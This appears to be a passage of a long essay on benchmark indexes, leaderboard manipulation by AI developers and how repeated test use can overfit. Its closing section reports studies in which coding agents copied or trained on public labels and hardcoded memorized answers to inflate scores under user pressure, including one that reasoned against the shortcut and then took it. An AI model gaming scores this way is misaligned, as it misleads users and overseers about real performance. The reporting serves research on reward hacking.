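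An index gives zero weight to everything it does not test. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employee who earns a bonus for a measured task gives up pay by working on other tasks, and so neglects them. In their starkest case, all tasks draw on the same pool of attention, the employee would do some work even for a flat wage, and the unmeasured task is essential. The best contract then has no bonus, because any bonus leads the employee to give all their attention to the measured task, while on a flat wage they are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

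A milder version shows how the effect depends on circumstances. A developer can improve a measured property by x and an unmeasured one by y. Customers reward each at a rate of 1, and the index adds a reward of w for x alone. The cost is x²/2 + y²/2 + cxy, where c represents how far the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and computing power. The developer does best with

x = (1 + w − c) / (1 − c²)

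y = (1 − c(1 + w)) / (1 − c²)

When c is 0.5 and the index offers no reward (w = 0), both properties improve by 0.67. With w = 1, the measured property improves by 2 and the unmeasured one doesn't improve at all. When c is zero, the two don't compete, and the unmeasured property's improvement, y, stays at 1 whatever the reward. When c is −0.5, work on one property makes work on the other easier, and raising w from 0 to 1 increases y from 2 to 2.67. Leaving a property out of an index therefore harms it only if improving it takes resources away from the properties the index measures.

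In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The paper proves that if the machine's optimization converges, each omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because any resources still spent on it could be used to increase the attributes that the objective rewards.

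Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, raising them equally. Total value rises from 16 to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. Revenue and engagement then keep rising to about 7.07 each, while diversity and well-being fall to zero. Total value ends at about 14.1, lower than at the start, although the system's objective rose throughout.

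In the general theorem, total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can get bad enough and that pushing the world far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Including more attributes doesn't prevent this if even one is still omitted.

The theorem also assumes that the resource limit stays fixed and that optimization continues until the score can rise no further. Neither assumption fits competition between AI companies very well. Better chips and methods raise the limit, so a company can improve coding and safety in the same year, and no company pursues only an index. The theorem seems to fit a model in training better, because a fixed reward can push the model much further.

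Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold every omitted attribute constant while it improves the others, or the person can keep revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. Revision guarantees improvement up to a point, if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Index operators make similar revisions. Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests four times between June and October 2026, and it added GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, in January and removed it in October. But the theorem assumes that the person can see every attribute, including those outside the objective, while an index operator mostly sees what the index tests.

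The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a different claim, that pursuing simple numbers can change what people value. In what Nguyen calls value capture, someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, and the simplified version takes over. For example, a person buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Holmström and Milgrom's employee neglects the unmeasured task for money but still knows that it matters, while a person whose values have been captured may stop noticing that it does. A research team might likewise start out wanting to build a useful model and end up wanting first place. This differs from metric capture, because the score could remain valid even as the team's aims narrowed around it. Nguyen supports the claim with examples and argument but does not measure how often value capture happens.

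### Is there one ability to measure?

Despite these problems, most readers of test results have to make a single choice, such as which model to buy, and somebody has to weigh each model's strengths against its weaknesses. A published index does this by the same rule for everyone. If readers had only the separate results of forty tests, each developer could advertise the ones it had won. Averaging also reduces the effect of luck, since independent errors on different tests partly cancel.

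An index can also remain useful after its original benchmarks saturate, because a common scale can link them to newer ones through models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind the ECI, uses such a scale to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms are improving and look for sudden accelerations. Any one of its benchmarks would cover too short a stretch of progress for these analyses.

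A single number makes most sense if the tests largely reflect a single ability. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether they do, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard covered twelve benchmarks, including four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or the use of software tools. It had 421 usable configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but the main analysis uses only the 96 with results on all twelve benchmarks.

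Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. A standard comparison with random data supported keeping only the first. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

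Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in this common factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the date trend from every benchmark cut the factor's share to 59.6%, but 96 configurations were too few to estimate the drop precisely, and the 95% interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The factor is still real, because newer models are better, but a ranking of models from different years depends a good deal on when they were released.

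In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. With linear methods, the factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks more accurately than the average did, so the extra information was not specific to economic tasks.

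The results favour a single index for broad comparisons. Its advantage is smaller for a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, because the shared trend over time no longer separates them and their particular strengths matter more. Zhu concludes that leaderboards should report individual benchmarks as well. The study can't establish whether economic benchmarks as a group add anything that academic ones miss, since the other three economic benchmarks were always among the predictors. It also didn't use a criterion from outside the leaderboard.

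### What targeting would do to a common factor

A common factor is a statistical regularity of the kind Goodhart warned about. Test scores probably rise together because more computing power and better data improve models at almost everything. If a developer trained specifically for two tests out of twelve, the scores on those two would diverge from the rest, and an analyst might notice. If the developer trained for all twelve, the scores could still rise together.

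Suppose a model's score on each test is g + h + e, where g is real ability, h is the effect of a general effort to do well on benchmarks, e is an error specific to the test, and all three are independent. If g has a variance of 1, e has a variance of 0.27, and no developer makes this effort, any two tests have a correlation of 0.79, the same as Zhu's average. An index that averages twelve tests then has a correlation of 0.99 with real ability. If developers instead differ in h as much as they differ in g, the correlation between tests rises to 0.88, which would make the index look more trustworthy in a factor analysis, but the index's correlation with real ability falls to 0.70.

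No one knows how large h is in practice, but it probably isn't zero or the same for everyone. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far these models trail proprietary ones.

### Profiles, thresholds and longer lists of tests

One alternative is to publish the separate results as a profile and let readers combine them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) formalizes this by giving each model a list of scores, which each user weights to produce their own ranking. A profile also shows buyers variation that a total hides. In Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but its category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

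But most readers don't have their own weights and may want someone to suggest some. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* suggests weights by profession, based on how often each capability comes up in the field's work. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. Because the weights are published, anyone can recompute the total or object to it. Developers can also see how much each improvement would raise the total.

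An evaluator can set a minimum score for each property when, as with safety, strength elsewhere should not compensate for failure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring a system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approving it for high-risk uses only if all five scores reach their thresholds. Under such a rule, model R would fail any refusal threshold above 30, however well it coded.

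Thresholds also have drawbacks. They give developers no reason to improve a property beyond the minimum, and a small measurement error can change the result for a system near the threshold. If an adequate system has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 77% chance of passing them all. For safety-critical uses, Saparning would require the lower end of each score's confidence interval to clear the threshold. This would make an inadequate system less likely to pass by chance, but it would also make an adequate system more likely to fail.

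*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) takes a middle course, ranking models by their distance from an ideal score on capability and safety. With straight-line distance, a model that scores 95 on capability and 45 on safety is 55 points from a perfect 100 on both, while a model that scores 70 on each is 42 points away. Both models average 70, but the balanced one ranks higher. A high score on one measure can still partly make up for a low score on the other, since a model with 100 and 45 would rank narrowly above one with 60 on each.

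Critics of indexes may object that averaging more tests only creates another target. Whether more tests help depends on how developers raise their scores. Return to the earlier model of a developer who can either make real improvements or do work that raises only the score, where a high k makes score-only work cheap. Suppose that the index averages n equally weighted tests, that real improvement raises all of them, and that each test needs its own trick. The reward for each trick is then only 1/n as large, and real improvement makes up

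1 / (1 + k/n)

of the gain in the index. With k = 3, the share is 25% for one test and 75% for nine. But if a single trick works on every test, the share stays at 25% however many tests the index contains.

Adding benchmarks therefore dilutes the effect of tricks that work on only one of them but does little against tricks that work on many, so variety matters more than number. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together make up 25% of the current Intelligence Index, and both have models work through a terminal and pass a suite of automatic tests. A developer that trained for this format could gain on both. More varied benchmarks would help, but they are hard to produce. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer method for doing so than anyone has for creating meaningful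 tests at the frontier.

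## How developers respond to published scores

A developer can raise its published score by building a better model. It can also test many versions and publish only the best score, submit repeatedly to a hidden test and learn from the results, or train its model for the kind of task the test contains. Some people defend each of these responses as ordinary engineering, and the evidence supports them more often than the usual talk of gaming suggests.

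### Choosing among private variants

Most of the argument about private testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as an academic project and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The prompts come from the public and keep changing, so there is no fixed list to memorize.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each model has a rating R, and the method assumes that

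P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes. Software then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A plain win rate would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model allows for each opponent's strength, and it can compare two models that never met, as long as other matches connect them.

Ratings near the top are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top-ranked model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. Small errors can therefore move a model several places. After n votes against equally strong opponents, a rating's standard error is roughly 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

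The calculation assumes that the votes on each model are an unbiased sample of what voters think of it. This assumption fails if a developer tests ten copies of a model and publishes only the one that did best, because the published votes are the ones that happened to turn out well. The winner's rating will on average be too high, as the selection formula shows.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often developers did this. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They assembled records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena had left private tests out of the data it released, so the researchers also collected 5,864 matches in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

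On the main leaderboard, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, and one each from xAI, Reka, Alibaba and StepFun. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model's output can misstate its origin, and the output of 14 models did not identify one.

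How much a developer gains from such testing is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which choosing the best of 10 variants added about 100 points, but an appendix to their paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ. The first figure requires their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second requires about 27. Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily and that the numbers had nothing to do with its platform.

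The simulation drew each variant's true rating, with no voting error, and chose the highest. The 100 points were therefore a real difference between the winner and the average variant, at least as judged by Arena's voters. This is a large advantage over a competitor with only one submission, but the winner's score isn't inflated.

In a live test in March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

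Arena replied that the paper had omitted the confidence intervals, which for the identical copies were about ±27 and ±20 points and overlapped. If these are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce it. The test is good evidence that chance alone can move a model four places, but two copies are too few to measure how much a developer gains by exploiting this.

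Several estimates of the gain from luck alone are now available, and they agree fairly well.

| Estimate by | Variants tested | Votes per model | Points gained by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 50 | 3,000 | 17.7 |
| Arena | 50 | 3,000 | about 11 |
| Messing | 27 | 3,464 | 10 |
| Messing | 27 | 163 (median) | 45 |

The 17.7 figure comes from an approximation that is too high for 50 variants; the exact average for normally distributed errors would be about 14. The independent estimates come from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which resampled 4,676 real Arena matches and projected the result to the number of votes a model typically has at launch. Luck could add 45 points when a model has few votes, but it adds closer to 10 at launch.

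Messing also considered replacing the human voters with a single AI judge using a single prompt. The advantage from 27 variants would still be 41 points after 3,464 votes, because more votes from the same judge do not average out its biases. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would cut the advantage to 7 points. Private selection may therefore be a bigger problem for automatically judged benchmarks than for the human-voted site where it became well known.

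Real variants differ in quality, so a developer gains from more than luck. Suppose the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from Singh and colleagues. After 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant would on average score about 47 points above the family's mean. By the selection formula, about 43 of those points would be real and 4 would be luck.

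Arena defended early testing of several variants by arguing that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying it is positive if early testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This argument is persuasive for someone choosing a chatbot, who will use the winning variant rather than the average one. It is less persuasive for an investor who treats first place as evidence of a laboratory's skill, because a competitor with a better family of models may rank lower if it submitted only one.

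The defence also assumes that Arena's voters reward what matters and that the model they vote on is the one people will get. Both assumptions came into question in April 2025.

### The Llama 4 case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In a launch statement, Meta's head of generative AI gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the provider with 27 private variants then took second place.

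The model that people could download was different. In a statement that Willison reproduced three days later, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable model was in 32nd place by 12 April, but cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

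heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions of models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the freely available model. Meta responded that it experimented with many versions and had tested one optimized for chat.

Meta probably tuned a model to please Arena's voters and then published that model's score alongside another product. People often cite the case as an example of choosing the luckiest variant, but luck worth 10 or 15 points is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. The score of 1417 may well have been an accurate measure of how much voters liked the experimental model. It was misleading because readers used it to judge a different model.

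### Arena's rules since then

Singh and colleagues had described the testing of multiple unreleased variants on Arena as undisclosed. Arena replied in 2025 that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also promised to state explicitly that providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier wording was at least unclear.

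Arena has tightened some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers whose models join the leaderboard shortly before public release to confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes a model if the two versions turn out to differ. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, and Arena's more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps it.

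Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and may withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number in testing, for example at three per provider. Arena has done neither, and instead marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release.

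Hays and colleagues point out that a developer cannot benefit from a lucky private test if Arena calculates the public rating only from votes collected after release. If the earlier votes remain in the calculation, the error shrinks more slowly, so an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 after another 3,000. Under either approach, readers are not told how many variants a developer tried.

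Fresh votes also don't remove the advantage developers gain by openly releasing near-identical models. Each copy gets its own votes and so its own chance of a lucky rating. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place, but a developer that enters ten copies raises its chance to 10/19, or 53%. Hays and colleagues proved that extra copies help under fairly general conditions, provided that the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. When they simulated votes using Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, some models rose seven or more places after their developer added a single copy.

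One proposal is to ask each developer to rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two identical copies of a model would have to name a favourite before the votes come in, so a lucky result for the other copy would no longer help. The method has a weakness when a developer cares about several leaderboards. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open one first, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model can't lower the open model's position among open models.

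### Submitting repeatedly to a hidden test

Many machine learning contests hide the answers but return a score for each submission. Each score reveals something about the answers, and a contestant can use many of them to build a high-scoring submission without learning anything about the problem.

A contestant who answers a test of 10,000 yes/no items at random gets about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50, so the score is usually within a percentage point of 50%. Suppose the contestant sends in 1,000 random submissions and, whenever one scores below half, swaps every yes and no in it, which puts it above half. The submissions then average 50.4%.

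The contestant then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 submissions on each item. On average, about 504 of the votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. With k submissions and n items, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. A hundred submissions would be enough for 53%, and 10,000 would give 79%. On new items the same method would still score 50%, since the votes contain information only about the answers to the old ones.

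Contest organizers had tried to prevent this by rounding scores and limiting how often people could submit, but there was little theory on whether these measures would work. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed an algorithm with a proof. The organizer chooses a step, say one percentage point. If a new submission beats the team's best score on the leaderboard by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps showing the old one.

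The attack on 10,000 items then makes almost no progress. Suppose the leaderboard shows 50% after the first random submission. The display changes only when a later submission scores above 51%, which is two standard deviations above average and happens about once in 44 attempts. The next change requires a score above 52%, or four standard deviations above average, and there is only about a 3% chance of getting one in 1,000 attempts. The contestant never learns which of the other submissions scored slightly above half and which slightly below, and so can't tell which to flip.

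Blum and Hardt also cover contestants who use cleverer methods and choose each submission in light of all earlier results. They proved that, with a suitable step, the displayed score very probably stays within

O((log(kn) / n)^(1/3))

of the true accuracy of the team's best submission so far, where O means up to a constant factor. The proof works because the display can change only a limited number of times, which limits how much a contestant can learn. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million on a 10,000-item test loosens the bound by only about 13%.

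The guarantee is fairly weak for small tests, because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items rather than the square root. It also applies only to the best submission. Earlier results had shown that no efficient method can accurately score every one of a very large number of adaptively chosen submissions, and this restriction lets the Ladder avoid that obstacle. The protection also reduces the feedback contestants get, since a real improvement of half a point would not appear on a board with a one-point step. Blum and Hardt offer a second version that sets the threshold from the data instead of using a fixed step.

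*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined how much this happens in practice, using more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle. During a contest, participants see their scores on one part of the hidden data. Kaggle bases the final ranking on another part, for which it has given them no scores. If participants had been fitting their methods to the visible scores, their results should have dropped on the second part.

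The two sets of scores were mostly close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Larger differences tended to occur where a test set was small or where the two parts of the data came from different sources, which could lower scores even if nobody had exploited the leaderboard. This is strong evidence that years of repeated submission did much less harm than it could have in the worst case. It also fits the ImageNet result, where models kept their ranking on new images.

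*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, testing the second gives a developer little new information and few new chances to score well by luck. A thousand submissions of similar models may therefore cause no more overfitting to the test set than a much smaller number of independent ones.

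Vitaly Feldman, Roy Frostig and Moritz Hardt (2019) showed that the worst-case attack becomes less effective as the number of categories grows. It works best on yes/no questions, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Most contestants also presumably submit methods they expect to work rather than random guesses.

Kaggle also gives contestants a reason to behave well, because the prize depends on data they cannot probe. A company that advertises a benchmark score benefits from the visible score itself, often with no second test to follow. The Kaggle evidence is therefore reassuring about repeated use of a test, but less so about cases where the reward depends on the visible score. However, a private benchmark for language models usually returns far fewer scores to each developer than the attack needs.

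### Training on the test task

A developer who knows what a test is like can raise a score without seeing any test items or receiving feedback on them. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). A developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose a mix of data because it does well on a benchmark. They distinguish the practice from contamination of the kind found in SWE-bench Verified and do not regard it as cheating. But it makes comparisons misleading when some developers have done much more of it than others.

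In one experiment, researchers tested more than 50 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into chatbots. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After adjusting for the amount of computation used in training, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K than those trained before.

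The researchers tested whether the newer models scored higher because developers had learned to get more ability out of the same computation. They gave every model the same extra training before testing it again, using about 100,000 other multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. The obvious explanation is that the newer models had already had similar practice.

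Two further checks support this explanation. When the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage over the rest similar to the one the newer models had. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no such lead under the usual format, where a model scores each possible answer as a continuation of the text. A lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the items as MMLU-style questions with lettered options, which suggests that much of the advantage on MMLU was skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

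Their remedy is to train every model on the same task data before comparing them. For example, model A might score 60 and model B 70, but after the same training A might score 78 and B 76. B had led because it was better prepared. Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) later applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The rankings from different benchmarks then matched much more closely, as one would expect if unequal preparation had caused many of the differences.

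The remedy suits a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works, or a company that plans to train the model further on its own tasks. The ordinary score is more useful to someone who will use the model without further training, provided that the test resembles the intended use. Model B really is better at the task today, and its developer could fairly say that preparing a model for useful work is part of developing it.

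The remedy is also harder to apply now than it was in 2024. It requires access to a model's weights or to a training service, which outsiders often lack for the strongest models. Training a model on multiple-choice questions costs little, but a benchmark of day-long software projects would require a lot of expensive training before anyone could be confident that two models were equally prepared.

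The best-known number from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a gain of up to 112%, comes from an experiment on training with Arena data, although people often quote it in discussions of private variants. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, with data from Arena matches making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They then measured how often each version's answers beat those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. The increase from the first to the last is 26 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms.

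MMLU scores did not rise. They were 66.5% with no Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%, so the training improved performance on ArenaHard without any sign of a wider benefit. But MMLU is multiple-choice, while ArenaHard requires open-ended answers. A model could become more helpful in conversation without learning more facts, so the MMLU results don't show that the ArenaHard gain was worthless.

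Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not measure gains on the live leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation was measured on models that developers had not trained this way, and it might be weaker among models trained for one of the two benchmarks. The objection is therefore sound about the exact size of the gain, but training on what Arena's users ask and prefer would probably help with those users to some degree.

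Developers had unequal access to such data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Testing private variants increases a developer's share. Cohere saw 5.9% of the prompts when it was testing one variant and 19.4% when it was testing three. Some prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with plenty of recent data would have seen some of the next month's test prompts, which makes it harder to distinguish training on the task from training on the test items.

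### Relying on leaderboards without trusting them

Scores that readers doubt can still influence which models they choose, which gives developers a reason to chase them. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers at the University of Waterloo about how they choose language models. Seven mentioned that developers can manipulate benchmarks, and one cited the Llama 4 case. Yet they described rankings as a rough guide that could still narrow the search, and one called a leaderboard "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

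Six of the eight participants expressed scepticism of this kind, and only three used leaderboards to narrow a search, although the paper presents the combination as a paradox that all eight shared. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and the interviewers showed them examples. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. The sample was eight people from one university, mostly doctoral students, so the study can describe attitudes but not how common they are.

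Developers can reasonably use a score they distrust. A ranking that reliably separates the top twenty models from the rest is useful to someone who will then try three of them, even if the order within the twenty mostly reflects noise and test preparation. All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, partly because the prompts came from real users. Five of them knew that people could manipulate the votes.

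However, researchers' private doubts about a leaderboard may do little to reduce the rewards for a high score. All three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect papers to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. Those in human-computer interaction, privacy and computer systems did not feel this pressure. A researcher who thinks little of a leaderboard may still have to use its top-ranked models to get a paper published, which gives developers a reason to seek a high rank.

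## What AI systems do when they can see their score

Developers respond to a published score over months, but an AI agent (a model that works through a task by running code and using other tools) can respond within minutes if it learns how it is doing. It may have up to three kinds of information: its current score, which shows whether its last change helped; the scoring rule, such as the code of a test, which shows what counts as success; and the labels, which are the correct answers. An agent that sees only its score has to work out the answers slowly, like a contestant who keeps submitting to a hidden test, while an agent that can read the labels can copy them and get a perfect score at once. Many experiments disclose two or three of these together, so it is often hard to tell which one caused the agent's behaviour.

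### Asking an agent for a higher score

People often supervise coding agents by watching one number and asking for a better one. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this kind of supervision. They split 1,000 census records into 600 training examples, 200 public examples and 200 hidden ones. The agent had to write a program that learned from the training examples to predict which of two income groups each person belonged to. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the program's accuracy on the public examples and asked for a higher score, for up to ten rounds. The agent therefore knew its score and how it was calculated. It could also read the public labels, and the prompt gave their location, but it had no access to the hidden examples.

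GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did five runs each. In all ten, the agent exploited the public labels to raise the score without improving the program's predictions for new people. Public accuracy reached 100% every time, while average accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first did this in round 1.4 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 often made several ordinary attempts first, and its average was round 3.6.

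The user's messages set a target of 95%, about 14 points above what the programs achieved on hidden examples, and no instruction forbade using the public labels. The result shows that these agents will take a shortcut when they can access the labels, the user wants a score they probably can't achieve honestly, and nobody has ruled the shortcut out. It doesn't show what they would do if they could see a score but not the labels.

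Chen and colleagues then built a larger test from 34 Kaggle contests involving tables, text and images. Agents now worked on projects with several files for up to 30 rounds, again with access to the score, the rule and the public labels. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, and 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%) involved exploitation. It occurred in every task and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The rate was 61.0% for the four GPT models and 27.3% for the five Claude models. DeepSeek R1 and the three Llama models accounted for the remaining cases, about 15 in 408 runs. The GPT models mostly copied the labels, while the Claude models more often trained on them.

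An AI judge identified these cases, and the true rate is probably somewhat higher. On 214 rounds that people also labelled, the judge missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly flagged two.

Models that did better on the hidden examples also tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. But there were only 13 models from four families, so the correlation may largely reflect the gap between the GPT and Claude models and the rest. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes mixed results elsewhere. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and a third found the opposite.

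Chen and colleagues measured the effect of pressure by changing only the tone of the user's messages. At each level of pressure, four agents each worked on three tasks, for a total of 12 runs.

| User's tone | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Hidden performance (relative rank, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25.0% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
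| Demanding | 75.0% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

The demanding tone was the default, so the 30% figure comes from fairly strong pressure. The dip for abusive messages may be chance, since it is the difference between nine runs and five. Hidden performance was best under the mildest tone. One likely reason is that a run ended once the public score was perfect, so an agent that copied the labels early had few rounds for real work.

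Instructions had a larger effect. Without a warning, exploitation occurred in all 12 runs. A reminder that the labels belonged to a held-out test reduced this to nine, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to one. In one run with the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that it should not train on the labels, then copied them into its answers. Its public score was a perfect 1.00 and its hidden score was 0.01.

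Exploitation doesn't always mean the underlying program is bad. On a task of rewriting Russian text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public examples and 0.97 on the hidden ones when it used the labels. With the labels banned, it scored 0.97 on both, so the shortcut had inflated its public score by 0.03 without making the program worse.

### Memorized answers and better methods

Agents also use feedback on a score to find out which of their ideas work. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had both a real problem to solve and a way to cheat. The task was to identify which verses of the Quran appeared in an error-filled transcript of someone's recitation and divide the transcript by verse. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts. They started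 from an empty program and had an hour to run up to 30 experiments, keeping a change only if the score improved. The score measured error, so lower was better, and the empty program scored 2.0.

At first, the agents worked on the same 258 recordings that determined their score. They saw the score after each experiment and could read the scoring program but not change it. For each recording they got wrong, a report also listed the right verses, so they had all three kinds of information.

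Codex finished with an average error of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude. All six runs found the same general method, but the final Codex programs had between 19 and 41 verse identifiers written into them, including answers to particular recordings, while Claude's had none. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, by which point all the Claude runs had stopped. Most of its final advantage came later, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much of that advantage came from discovery rather than memorization.

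The researchers therefore ran the same agents again, with 151 recordings to work on and 107 in a hidden test. This time, no final program contained memorized verse identifiers. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers credit "one paragraph of disclosure", the notice telling the agents that a hidden test existed. But they had also added the test itself, stopped reporting the right verses, and isolated the runs from one another after a Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the experiment can't separate the effects of these four changes.

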